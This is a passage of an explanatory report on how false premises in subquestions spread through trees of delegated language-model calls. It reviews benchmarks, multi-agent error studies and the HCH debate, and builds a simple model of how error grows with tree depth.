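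Chen and colleagues also varied the evidence in the prompt and found that adding structured information relevant to the flaw helped more than adding more text. This finding is hard to apply in a decomposition tree. A parent could give the subcall its whole file, but the subcall might miss the line about the South Bridge among hundreds of others. Sending only that line would work better, but to select it, the parent would already have to treat its own premise as doubtful.

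*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, October 2026) examines how to answer flawed questions about a database, a problem that Kaplan's CO-OP program addressed in the 1970s. A language model receives a question in English and the database's schema, which describes its tables and columns, and writes an SQL query. Lin and colleagues made a flawed version of each of 1,800 sound questions.

Without a warning, the 16 models, including several from late 2026, detected 31.9% of the flaws on average. Newer models did better than older ones from the same family, but even the best, Claude Opus 5.5, missed just over half of the flaws. It detected 49.2%, compared with 28.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, while GPT-6.1 Sol detected 41.7%, compared with 26.1% for GPT-5.4.

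Average detection rose sharply, to 67.2%, after a short warning that the question might contain errors and that the models had to assess its validity before answering. The warning contained no information about the database, so the models must already have been able to find many of the flaws they had missed. Some of the gain may come from general suspicion, because the models also rejected some sound questions. The new prompt also added a field for stating whether the question was valid, and the experiment doesn't separate the field's effect from the warning's. If a subcall has only an answer field, adding a place to object might matter as much as telling it to look for errors.

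The averages cover very different flaws, many of which are not false presuppositions. With the warning, models detected 92.3% of the questions that conflicted with the schema, the type closest to a false premise, and 97.2% of those that contradicted themselves. They detected only 24.2% of ambiguous questions and 19.3% of those with an unclear purpose. The warned models usually found visible conflicts, but the bridge question contains none that a subcall could see, so these high rates are little reason to expect a subcall to object to it.

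Lin and colleagues also classified 8,000 failures by what the model had done to make the question answerable. In 72.6% of them, it had added an interpretation or a value that nothing in the prompt supported. For instance, when asked about "person with id 5" in a database without a table of persons, a model might assume that the user meant an actor and write the query. This looks a lot like accommodation, because the question presupposes that the database contains persons and the model supplies some.

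### From users' questions to subquestions

All of these tests present their questions as coming from a user, not from a parent call working on a larger task, so applying their rates to machine-written subquestions is an inference. The inference is reasonable because a subcall is often the same kind of model as those tested and receives its subquestion as an ordinary written request. But the actual rates in a decomposition tree could be higher or lower.

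They might be too high because users sometimes press their beliefs on a model. Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect that models treat a user's strong wording as a sign that the user wants agreement. A parent has less reason to call a claim widely accepted, and its subquestions may be worded more neutrally.

These figures might be too low because the test designers planted the flaws on purpose, and often checked that they were really there, whereas a parent's false premise is one that the parent itself accepted. In the delegation experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues, the orchestrator and its executors were copies of one model, so an executor working from memory would probably have accepted the same wrong details. A subcall running a different model might object more often, but none of these tests included one.

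False premises are also rarer in a tree than in most of these tests. A rate of 50% here means half of the flawed questions, and does not measure how many subquestions are flawed.

### Would a careful person admit the limit?

The tests leave out the original bridge example, in which the only evidence against the premise is in the parent's file. In that case, even a better model could at most say that it hasn't seen the inspection report. Alignment researchers have argued over whether even a thoughtful person would do that when discussing HCH, the idealised tree in which every worker is a copy of Hugh.

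Defenders of HCH think a capable and cautious Hugh would object to a false premise. A copy that could not answer its question would say so, and might suggest what else to try. The tree might then be slow or unhelpful, but it would be unlikely to return a wrong answer. Because HCH doesn't limit how much labour Hugh can use, he could also devote more than 99% of it to avoiding mistakes. He could pass a hard question on unchanged to many separate teams, have them criticise each other's work, ask at every step whether he had misunderstood something, and attach to each subquestion a pointer back to the parent's workspace.

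Critics reply that someone who lacks context may not know that they lack it. A person who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake usually can't tell who would be able to, either, so asking somebody else leaves them with the same problem of whom to trust. Asking more copies of Hugh which questions he has forgotten to ask may not help either, because they may forget the same ones. Watching the tree at work doesn't help much, since an observer who doesn't know what should be there won't notice that it is missing. The critics also object that if defenders answer every problem by saying Hugh would deal with it, the plan depends on a long list of things Hugh must remember to do, and nobody has written that list.

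The defenders accept that such a list exists, and say that if anyone could write it out in full, there would be no need to put a person in the tree. They expect that a carefully chosen team, given enough time, would find the precautions it needs, because people discussing HCH have found a fix for each problem raised so far. The critics do not think these fixes show that the team would find problems nobody has raised.

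The critics have the better argument about bare subquestions. Nothing in "Why did the 2021 inspection find corrosion on the North Bridge?" suggests that the corrosion is more doubtful than the existence of the bridge. Hugh could say he has not seen the report, but he could say something similar about almost every question he receives, and his parent would soon learn to ignore such caveats.

The pointer back to the parent's workspace would make a real difference, because Hugh could open the file and read the words "South Bridge". He would still have to think of opening it and then notice the mismatch. Hugh is a person, so the Moses illusion applies to him. In a Dutch experiment in Büttner's table, people told to put accuracy first still missed 18.3% of the distorted questions, compared with 32.9% for those told to balance accuracy and speed. Those participants answered one short question after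 another, and someone with fifteen minutes and the file would probably do better.

The defenders are less confident about systems that people could build, which can't use many teams or endless checking. The executors in the delegation experiment had no teams, no endless checking, and no pointer back to the user's request.

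## What the parent does with a bad answer

In the bridge example, the parent gets back one sentence saying that road salt is the likely cause of the corrosion. The word "likely" expresses some doubt about the cause, but none about whether the North Bridge has corroded. Whether the mistake spreads further now depends on the parent.

### What the subcall leaves out

A subcall that can search produces more than an answer. It writes queries, fails to open some pages, and may find evidence against its answer. In the delegation experiment, Stojanovska and colleagues kept all of this from the orchestrator to keep its context short, which is a large part of the reason to delegate. Passing on the full record would restore the missing information but give up most of that benefit.

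Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, explain how short messages hide doubt. In their example, an agent has to choose one of three search queries. It might give the first a probability of 95%, or it might split 36%, 34% and 30% across the three. It sends the same query in both cases, so the recipient can't tell a firm choice from a near tie. They call this confidence laundering, because a shaky decision turns into a clean query or a fluent answer that the next agent trusts too much. The next agent can still judge whether the answer looks plausible, but it can't recover the alternatives the first agent almost chose.

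Their argument is mostly conceptual, with a small experiment on Qwen-1.5B, a very small model. They sampled 20 answers to each question and counted the model as uncertain when the answers varied a lot. A program then had to pick out the uncertain cases. It did best when given data from inside the model along with the answer. A score or a written description of the doubt supplied only part of what the answer alone left out.

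False premises are harder to handle because the subcall may have no doubt to pass on. The undecided agent had at least some internal sign of its indecision. The subcall in the bridge example may be fairly sure about salt and may never have considered which bridge it was. The parent would then get no warning, even if it received every doubt the subcall had.

### An answer that seems to confirm its question

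The parent's subquestion was why the inspection found corrosion on the North Bridge, and the answer gave a cause. The parent can easily treat that answer as further evidence of corrosion, since something that never happened has no cause.

How strongly a direct answer supports the premise depends on how often the subcall flags false premises. Suppose the parent assigns its premise a 90% probability, and the subcall flags half of all false premises and no true ones. Out of 100 such subquestions, the 90 with true premises get direct answers, and so do 5 of the 10 with false premises. A direct answer should therefore raise the parent's confidence from 90% to 90 out of 95, or about 95%. If the subcall can't detect false premises at all, all 100 subquestions get direct answers, and the parent's confidence should stay at 90%.

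The bridge subcall is in the second position because it was not given the inspection report. If the parent becomes more confident that the bridge is corroded after reading "road salt", it is counting its own assumption twice, once when it wrote the question and again when the answer repeated it.

### What could alert the parent

The parent may detect a problem if the answer conflicts with another subcall's answer, with information the parent already has, or with the root question.

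Two subcalls can disagree only if at least one has information that doesn't come from the parent's mistake. Suppose the parent also asks what it would cost to treat the North Bridge's corrosion and how long the corroded parts will last. All three answers will be consistent, because the parent put the same false premise in all three questions.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into six arrangements of agents, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy, that answered questions drawing on several documents. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents that read the shared input received the same error, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. The largest of the three models, a 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, scored best before the errors but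 still lost 21 to 33 points when the agents shared an error.

Part of this gap exists because an error given to only one agent has fewer routes to the final answer, whether or not other agents notice a conflict. But the other agents still had the correct input. Subcalls in a tree often don't, so a parent that has misread its file is closer to the shared-error case.

A conflict can also look harmless. The orchestrator that adopted a guess of 1913 for *The Calamity Club* also had to find publication dates for four other books. All five were published in 2026. A 1913 date might have seemed odd among recent ones, but the user had not said that the books came from the same year.

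The parent's knowledge is a poor check on a premise that the parent supplied. In the bridge example, it could reread the inspection report, but an answer that matches its expectations gives it no reason to. It has nothing to compare the answer with if the facts are newer than its training data. When the answer conflicts with the parent's memory, the memory may be wrong, as it was for the orchestrator that overruled a correct publication date. Stojanovska and colleagues still don't recommend that orchestrators accept every answer, because executors make mistakes too, for instance when several books share a title.

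Among their four models, Claude and Qwen3 mostly questioned doubtful answers, while GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b rarely did and more often sent the task out again. GPT-5 resent up to 54% of its tasks on older growth rates. A second attempt can expose a misread page but is unlikely to expose a false premise in the question.

The root question helps the parent catch a bad answer only if the two conflict. The county asked which of two bridges to repair first, so a recommendation for the wrong bridge still fits the question. If the county had asked how to deal with the rust on the South Bridge, an answer about the North Bridge would have stood out. Similarly, the user who asked when *The Night We Met* was released had not said it was a book, so a song's release year did not conflict with the request.

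Agents often fail to use evidence against an error even when it is available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs of agent systems to their original errors. In the most common path, an agent forms a belief during the task and sends it to another agent, which then acts on it. Typically, five recorded steps separated the original error from the visible failure. In one of the systems, Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs several specialised agents. In 90% of its failed runs, the record contained contradicting evidence that the agents had not used. The system detected that something was wrong in 41% of them, because the orchestrator keeps a log that flags loops, but it did not respond effectively. Since all of these runs failed, the figures can't show how often agents use such evidence and recover.

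### Transmission probability

The transmission probability is the chance that a parent given a corrupted answer returns a corrupted answer. It depends on whether the bad answer would change the parent's result as well as on how readily the parent accepts it. If the South Bridge carries nearly all of the county's lorries, the parent may recommend repairing it first despite the bad answer about salt. Suppose a corrupted answer would change the result 60% of the time, and the parent catches and repairs a quarter of those cases. The transmission probability is then 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%.

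*PropUQ-MAS* (2026), a method for estimating uncertainty in multi-agent systems, similarly treats each link between agents as a possible channel for errors. In its model, an agent's output is wrong if the agent makes its own mistake or if at least one agent that feeds it passes on an error. A parent that received a bad answer might have failed anyway, so to separate the two causes, researchers need to know how often it fails with sound answers.

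A parent can spoil a result even when every subcall has done its work properly. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces the errors in the final reports of three research systems to the agent where they began. The orchestrator, which acts as the parent, accounted for 52.6% of them in one system, 84.7% in another and all of them in the third. In the first two systems, most of the errors concerned citations rather than false premises.

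### Corrupting the answers on purpose

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) came close to measuring transmission while testing whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. If it does, changing the reasoning should often change the answer.

"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" compares three methods. With chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in a single context before it answers. With chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them, still in one context. With factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate context, and a final call uses the subquestions and their answers to answer the original question. Factored decomposition forms a small tree, except that a later subquestion can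 include the answer to an earlier one.

The researchers tested an early relative of Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections. To corrupt a piece of reasoning, they chose a step at random and had the same model, in a different context, add a mistake to it. In the two decomposition methods, a step was a subquestion with its answer. The model then rewrote all the later steps to follow from the altered one and gave a final answer. The researchers did this for three different steps in each piece of reasoning. In a separate test, they had the user suggest a wrong answer before the model began.

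| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without interference | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after corruption | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The 33.6% counts every changed answer, including any that went from wrong to right, and some of the added mistakes were harmless, so it is not a transmission probability. The researchers judged that over two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If all the changes came from those samples, factored decomposition passed on at most about half of the mistakes that mattered, and chain of thought about one in seven. These figures are rough because the two-thirds estimate covers all three methods together.

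An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. The model may have detected and corrected the mistake, or its answer may not have depended on the reasoning at all. Correction is the behavior that would be useful in a tree, but the test scores both cases the same way.

The model is now several generations old, and newer work raises another problem with tests of this kind. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes an experiment that separately altered a chain of reasoning and its final stated answer. A model with 8 billion parameters followed a wrong stated answer 65% of the time when the reasoning was sound, and was correct 99% of the time when the reasoning was corrupted but the stated answer was right. So a test that corrupts the reasoning and lets the conclusion change with it may largely measure whether the model copies the conclusion. If parents behave like this, sending them the subcall's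 reasoning along with its answer would help less than one might hope. However, the experiment used only small models, and a stronger parent might read the reasoning more carefully.

### Easier to audit and easier to mislead

Radhakrishnan and colleagues considered it a strength of factored decomposition that its final answers changed so often, because they wanted people to be able to check a model's work. Checking the written steps is of little use if they don't affect its final answer. But a parent that relies on its sub-answers will also rely on the bad ones. If the county's parent changes its recommendation whenever the answer about corrosion changes, a reviewer knows to check that answer, but a false answer will also send the money to the wrong bridge.

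Seeing sub-answers seems to help people judge a result. In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, 2022), 50 participants predicted whether a system had answered a question correctly. Half of the system's answers were right, so guessing would have scored 50%. Participants scored 58.2% when they saw only the question and the answer, 56.6% when they also saw subquestions, and 63.5% when they saw the system's answers to the subquestions as well.

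This gain is modest, and the system had not used the sub-answers to reach its result. The researchers asked it the subquestions separately, as a spot check. Sub-answers that a parent relied on might be more informative, but they would still do little to expose a plausible false premise.

Separate contexts did partly protect factored decomposition when the user suggested a wrong answer. It lost 9.2 points, less than half as much as either of the other methods. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had expected it to do better as long as the subquestions didn't repeat the suggestion, because the subcalls wouldn't see it. A false premise is part of the subquestion, so separate contexts don't protect against it in this way.

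### People who could have asked

Information moves up through human organisations in a similar way. Somebody examines the evidence and reports only their conclusion, and the people above work from that. In *Organizations*, March and Simon (1958) called the resulting loss of information uncertainty absorption. Organisations can hardly avoid it, because managers who read all the evidence themselves would gain little from having staff.

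The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes a serious example from its investigation of why American agencies had believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The committee's fourth conclusion, which OnTheIssues reproduces, was that parts of the agencies' joint estimate of October 2002 suffered from "layering". In a few significant instances, analysts had built on earlier judgments "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments". The committee's members supported this unanimously, according to a press release published by the Acronym Institute.

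The committee's chapter on chemical weapons uses the agencies' judgments as headings, and two of them together express doubt about a detail but not about the assumption behind it. In one, the agencies admit that they have little specific information about Iraq's stockpile, and estimate it at probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly as much as 500. The other states that "Baghdad Has Chemical Weapons". After the invasion, investigators found no such stockpile. The committee may not have had these two judgments in mind when it described layering, but they follow the same pattern as the subcall's reply, which hedged about the salt but not about the corrosion.

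Unlike a subcall, an intelligence analyst can ask the person who wrote an earlier judgment how sure they were. The committee's report says the CIA also taught new analysts to question key assumptions, but the committee concluded that managers had not encouraged them to do so. Asking is also not much use when everyone shares the same premise, and the committee blamed "group think", meaning that analysts, collectors and managers all presumed that Iraq had active weapons programmes.

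The committee did question the agencies, and its review took a year. The agencies first handed over about 15,000 pages of assessments and the reporting behind them. The committee's staff later had to ask separately for any intelligence that contradicted those assessments, and it arrived about a month after they asked. In all, the staff made almost 100 requests for further material and interviewed more than 200 people. A parent call could query its subcalls far faster, but something would have to prompt it to do so. The committee had a reason to ask questions because, when it began its formal review in June 2003, American troops had been in Iraq for more than two months without finding the weapons.

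## How the damage grows with depth

The false answer about road salt had to pass through only one parent to affect the county's root answer. An error that starts further down has to pass through more parents, so it is less likely to reach the root. But a deeper tree also has many more subquestions, any of which might have a false premise. Whether depth makes the root answer less reliable depends on which effect is stronger.

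### A simple model

The arithmetic below shows when each effect is stronger. It uses an illustrative model made for this report, with assumed numbers rather than measured ones.

A model of how the damage grows with depth uses four quantities: the branching factor b, the depth d, the transmission probability t, and the probability e that a subquestion has a false premise and the subcall answers it anyway. If 6% of subquestions have a false premise and subcalls object to half of those, e is 3%.

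The first level below the root has b subquestions, the second has b^2, and level k has b^k. An error that starts at level k has to get past k parents, counting the root, so it reaches the root answer with probability t^k. On average, then, level k contributes e × (bt)^k errors. Adding up the levels gives the expected number of errors that reach the root:

e × [bt + (bt)^2 + ... + (bt)^d]

If bt is more than 1, each new level adds more errors at the root than the level above it did. If bt is less than 1, each new level adds fewer, and the total stays below e × bt / (1 − bt) however deep the tree is. With three subquestions per parent, bt is less than 1 only if t is below 1/3, so parents have to stop more than two thirds of corrupted answers.

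Each error follows a single path to the root, and each parent on that path either passes it on or stops it, so errors don't multiply on the way up. Total damage grows with depth only because a deeper tree has more places where errors can start.

The expected number of errors isn't the same as the chance that the root answer is wrong, because several errors can arrive at once. To get that chance, suppose that errors start independently of each other, and that each corrupted answer has its own independent chance t of corrupting the parent. Let r(h) be the probability that a call h levels above the bottom of the tree returns a corrupted answer. At the bottom, that is just e:

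r(0) = e

A call higher up returns a sound answer only if its own question was sound and none of its b subcalls corrupted it. So

r(h) = 1 − (1 − e) × (1 − t × r(h − 1))^b

The root question comes from the user, and the model takes it to be sound, which leaves only the second condition:

root failure = 1 − (1 − t × r(d − 1))^b

### A tree with 39 subquestions

A tree with three branches per question and three levels below the root has 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 subquestions. If e is 3% and parents pass on 90% of corrupted answers, the chance of a corrupted answer is 3% at the bottom level, 11% at the next and 28% just below the root. The root answer is then wrong about 59% of the time. If parents pass on only 30%, the chances are 3%, 6% and 8%, and the root answer is wrong about 7% of the time.

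This table gives the chance of a wrong root answer at different tree depths, still with three branches and e at 3%. The middle column uses the 45% transmission probability from the earlier example.

| Depth | Subquestions | t = 0.3 | t = 0.45 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| 2 | 12 | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| 3 | 39 | 7% | 15% | 59% |
| 4 | 120 | 8% | 22% | 90% |
| 5 | 363 | 10% | 29% | 99% |

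As the tree gets deeper, the failure rate levels off at about 15% when t is 0.3 and at about 66% when t is 0.45.

In the first row, with one level of delegation, the failure rates of the three kinds of parent differ by only five percentage points, which a small test could easily miss. At five levels, one kind fails a tenth of the time and another nearly always. So an experiment with a single level of delegation, like the one by Stojanovska and colleagues, is weak evidence about a deep tree unless it also measures how often parents pass on bad answers.

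People split questions to make them easier, and easier questions might have fewer false premises. By the model's rough estimate, when t is 0.9, going from two levels to three leaves the root answer no worse only if e falls from 3% to about 1%. When t is 0.3, e only has to fall to about 2.1%.

The transmission probability t can depend on the branching factor b, because a parent with more answers may rely less on each. Suppose only one of a parent's b answers decides its result, and the parent never catches an error. Then t averages 1/b, and bt is exactly 1 for any number of branches. If a parent instead adds up the costs of ten repairs, any wrong cost makes the total wrong, so t is close to 1 and bt is close to 10. A broad tree is therefore most dangerous when each result depends on every answer.

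The model also leaves out errors that spread from one branch to another before the parent combines their answers. This happens when a wrong answer goes into the next subquestion, as Peter Jackson's name did in the question about *The Hobbit*. Such errors would make failure more likely than the table shows. The value of t is also probably higher near the top, where messages have lost most of their detail.

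### Premises that pass down the tree

The assumption that false premises start independently is the least realistic part. Suppose the subcall that gets the question about the North Bridge splits it again. It might ask which parts of the bridge the salt has corroded, how fast the corrosion is spreading, and how much salt the county spreads there each winter. The first two questions repeat the false premise. The third assumes nothing false, but the subcall will use even a correct answer to explain corrosion that doesn't exist.

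A false premise affects more subquestions at each level down the tree. In the tree with 39 subquestions, a false premise in one first-level subquestion affects the 12 below it. Together, these 13 subquestions make up a third of the tree, and they are all about a problem that doesn't exist.

The recursion can handle this if e counts only new false premises. A subcall that has accepted a false premise will return a corrupted answer unless one of its own subcalls flags the premise, so further bad questions below it don't affect the root. But the distinction matters when measuring e. Suppose an auditor reads every subquestion in many trees of this size and finds that 3% have a false premise that the subcall accepted. With t at 0.9, 59% of the root answers would be wrong if each premise had started separately. If every false premise instead passes to all the questions below it, only about 1.2%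 of the subquestions introduce a new one, and 29% of the root answers would be wrong.

For a given number of bad questions, then, inheritance means fewer bad root answers, but inherited errors are much harder to catch. If twelve subcalls below a false premise each had an independent 10% chance of detecting it, at least one would do so 72% of the time. But none of the twelve has the inspection report, and copies of one model tend to miss the same things. If they all detect it or all miss it together, the chance that any of them detects it is still 10%.

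A vote among subanswers doesn't help when they share a false premise. Shared premises are also one reason that multiplying the confidence of each step doesn't give the confidence of the root answer. Two well-known results that seem to show long computations can survive frequent errors both rely on kinds of independence that a shared premise removes.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann considered a similar problem in *Probabilistic Logics* (1956), about machines made of parts that sometimes fail. The parts can be logic gates, which take a few bits (0s or 1s) as input and output one bit. A noisy gate sometimes outputs the wrong bit. Von Neumann alternated stages of computation with stages of error correction, and showed that a machine can stay reliable if each of its three-input gates fails less than 0.73% of the time. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise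 for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991) recounts this history and finds the exact limit on the failure rate for one class of machine.

In a formula, each gate sends its output to only one other gate, so a formula has the same shape as a decomposition tree. If three-input gates each fail less than one time in six, a large enough formula can compute any function of its inputs and be right more often than a coin toss by some fixed margin. At or above that failure rate, the formula's error rate approaches one half as the function's number of inputs grows, however the designer arranges the gates.

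One in six is a lot of failure, and it is fair to ask why a decomposition tree can do so badly at 3%. The difference comes from how the machine corrects itself. It computes the same bit three times and feeds the copies into a majority gate, which puts out whichever value at least two of them have. If each copy is wrong with probability a and the gate itself fails with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

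ε + (1 − 2ε) × (3a^2 − 2a^3)

When each copy has a small chance a of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong depends on a^2, because two copies have to be wrong at once. If each majority gate has its own error rate ε of 3% and the initial inputs are correct, the output is wrong 3.0% of the time after one layer and 3.2% after two. The rate never exceeds about 3.3%, however many layers follow.

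A parent in a decomposition tree gets answers to three different questions. If the answer about the bridge's condition is wrong, a majority vote can't correct it, because the other two answers are about traffic and cost. The parent's error rate therefore grows with bt times the error rate one level below, not with the square of that rate.

A designer could copy the machine's method by running the whole bridge branch many times and taking a vote. Hajek and Weller do this in their proof, where layers of majority gates combine independent copies of each smaller formula. But the proof assumes that the gates fail independently of each other and of their inputs, and that the designer can have as many error-free copies of the formula's original inputs as needed. A false premise works like a wrong input. A vote among twenty-seven runs of the bridge branch would very reliably produce an explanation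 of the North Bridge's corrosion, because every run would start from the same false sentence about the bridge.

The limit of one in six also assumes that every gate fails at exactly the same known rate, a condition Hajek and Weller call "reliably unreliable". If gates may also fail less often than the stated rate, the known methods work up to a rate of about 8.4%, and the true limit lies between 8.4% and one in six. Subcalls surely vary more than gates do, so neither figure is a safety margin for a tree of language models, even for ordinary mistakes.

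### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes using language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong would fail, on average, after about a hundred moves.

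Their system, MAKER, gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. Each call returned the next move and the new position, which went into the next call's prompt. For every move, MAKER drew several answers and stopped when one was three votes ahead of any other. It also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake.

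The arithmetic explains why a few votes were enough. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, there is only one competing wrong answer, and the winner needs a lead of k votes. The right answer then wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If p is 99% and k is 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, which would give about a one in three chance of finishing the puzzle. If p is 99.9%, that chance rises to about 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

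Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than the wrong one and repeated answers fail independently. Meyerson and colleagues tested the second condition on a puzzle whose steps are nearly all alike. They ran 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice and found none that went wrong both times. In the full run, some moves were still much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When the system repaired badly formatted answers instead of throwing them out, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would explain.

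A subquestion with a hidden false premise fails the first condition. Suppose that 10% of the time a subcall disputes that the North Bridge has corroded, and otherwise it explains the corrosion. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, voting cuts the chance of catching the error from 10% to about 0.14%. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt to make errors more independent, which could help with odd failures on particular wordings. But a faithful rewording of the bridge question would still say that the North Bridge had corroded.

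The puzzle does have something like a premise, because each call takes the position of the disks from the call before it. A wrong position would have caused errors in every later call. Unlike the bridge subcall's prompt, each prompt in the puzzle contained everything needed to work out the next position. Mistakes were therefore ordinary slips that other calls were unlikely to repeat, so voting could stop them from spreading.

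Meyerson's team also fixed the strategy in advance, so the main experiment tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can write good subquestions. In a preliminary version, agents proposed ways to split a problem and other agents voted on the proposals. The team reports promising results with this version on multiplying large numbers. Multiplication is also a favorable test case, because the question contains all the information needed to answer it.

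### What experiments on agents have found

People often quote much larger figures for how errors grow among agents. The best-known come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets. The centralized team has an orchestrator and works much like a one-level tree. In the independent team, agents work alone and the system simply joins their outputs. Agents in the decentralized team debate each other, and the hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents.

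Kim and colleagues report two kinds of "error amplification". One compares how often teams and single agents fail at the task. The other, the trace-level factor, uses the text agents produce while working to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. This table lists the trace-level factors, the average success rates, and the ratio of failures calculated from those rates.

| Arrangement | Trace-level factor | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent |
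|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues found that teams failed tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, slightly more than the averages in the table imply. The factor of 17 is a trace-level measure. It can't be a ratio of wrong answers, because single agents already failed 53% of the time, and a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.9. Kim and colleagues also found no significant link between the trace-level factor and success after accounting for other features of the teams, such as how efficiently they worked. The task-level ratio is the relevant one for estimating how often a tree gives a wrong root answer.

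The results behind that average varied widely by task. On financial analysis, the centralized team failed 0.57 times as often as a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, it failed 1.7 times as often. The financial questions split naturally into parts that agents could research separately, such as regulatory news and a company's official filings. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the last, and splitting them created unnecessary work. The team and the single agent also had equal budgets, so each agent in the team had fewer turns. Some of the extra failures came from this limit and not from errors spreading.

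Errors can also shrink as they pass from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten familiar topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored each from 0 to 1, with higher scores for weaker support. The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains and from 0.422 to 0.272 in the three-agent chains.

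The lower score came with a small drop in factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, from 78.9% to 76.9% in the three-agent chains. When they followed individual claims from one agent to the next, 35.2% of the changes were corrections and 19.4% made a claim less wrong. The next agent kept the error in 21.3% of cases and made it worse in 7.3%. Another 11.4% of claims disappeared, so part of the improvement came from leaving claims out.

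It isn't clear how much of the fall is due to the chain's length. Each model's average score matches the score for one position, which implies that the main runs always put GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. Adding a third agent therefore also meant ending with Llama, which produced the best-supported claims. In a comparison of different orders, three-agent chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, worse than those that ended with Llama but better than the roughly 0.42 that GPT-5.3 scored when it went first. Coming later therefore seemed to help, but by less than the fall in the headline figures.

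These chains had two advantages over a decomposition tree. Every agent saw the original prompt, and the models already knew about the topics, so a later agent had some basis for rejecting an earlier one's claim. A chain also has only one branch, so b is 1 and bt in the model above can't be more than 1. Jamshidi and colleagues describe further runs with planted errors and with chains of five and seven agents, but report no results from them.

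A third study, *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), fitted a mathematical model to the spread of a single false claim. It counts an agent as having adopted the claim if the agent's output states the claim or depends on it. The second condition is useful here because an agent can rely on a false premise without repeating it. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim has an independent probability β of passing it to each agent that reads its output. The chance that an agent picks up the claim from at least one source is 1 minus the product of the chances that each source fails to pass it on, which is the same form as the recursion for the tree. Agents can also drop the claim, at a rate δ.

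The fitted value of β was 0.92 when messages passed through layers of agents, and 0.85 when agents in the same layer could also talk to each other. It was 0.67 when all messages went through a central agent and 0.37 when agents talked to each other without one. Agents almost never dropped the claim once they had it, and δ was at most 0.025 in every arrangement. The fitted curves followed the observed spread closely, but fitting a curve with two adjustable parameters is easier than predicting the spread in advance.

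Xie and colleagues also derive a test for whether a claim will spread in its early stages. It spreads if β × ρ is greater than δ, where ρ measures how strongly the network of messages feeds back on itself. This test differs from checking whether bt exceeds 1. In a tree where answers only travel upwards, no message ever returns to its sender, so ρ is zero and the test predicts no growth. Growth in the tree comes from having more places for errors to start, which a model of one claim leaves out.

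These studies give rough values of t both above and below 1/3. In the chains, 29% to 48% of claims kept an error through one hand-off, depending on whether weakened errors count. The fitted adoption rates run from 37% to 92%, but they are probably higher than t because an agent can adopt a false claim and still reach the right result. In the older test by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, at most about half of the planted mistakes that mattered changed the final answer. With three branches, bt would range from about 0.9 to 2.8 at these rates.

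None of these experiments planted false premises in trees of different depths, so they don't test the model's main prediction. They also measure t mostly with errors that an agent could have recognised from what it knew or was given. t may well be higher for a premise that only the inspection report contradicts.

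## Checking premises before answering

In the model of a deep tree, e is the chance that a subquestion has a false premise and the subcall answers it anyway. The parent can lower e by rewriting a subquestion to remove doubtful assumptions, or the subcall can lower it by listing the question's premises and verifying each one before answering. Most subquestions have only true premises, so a check also has to accept those, and current methods are much worse at accepting true premises than at rejecting false ones.

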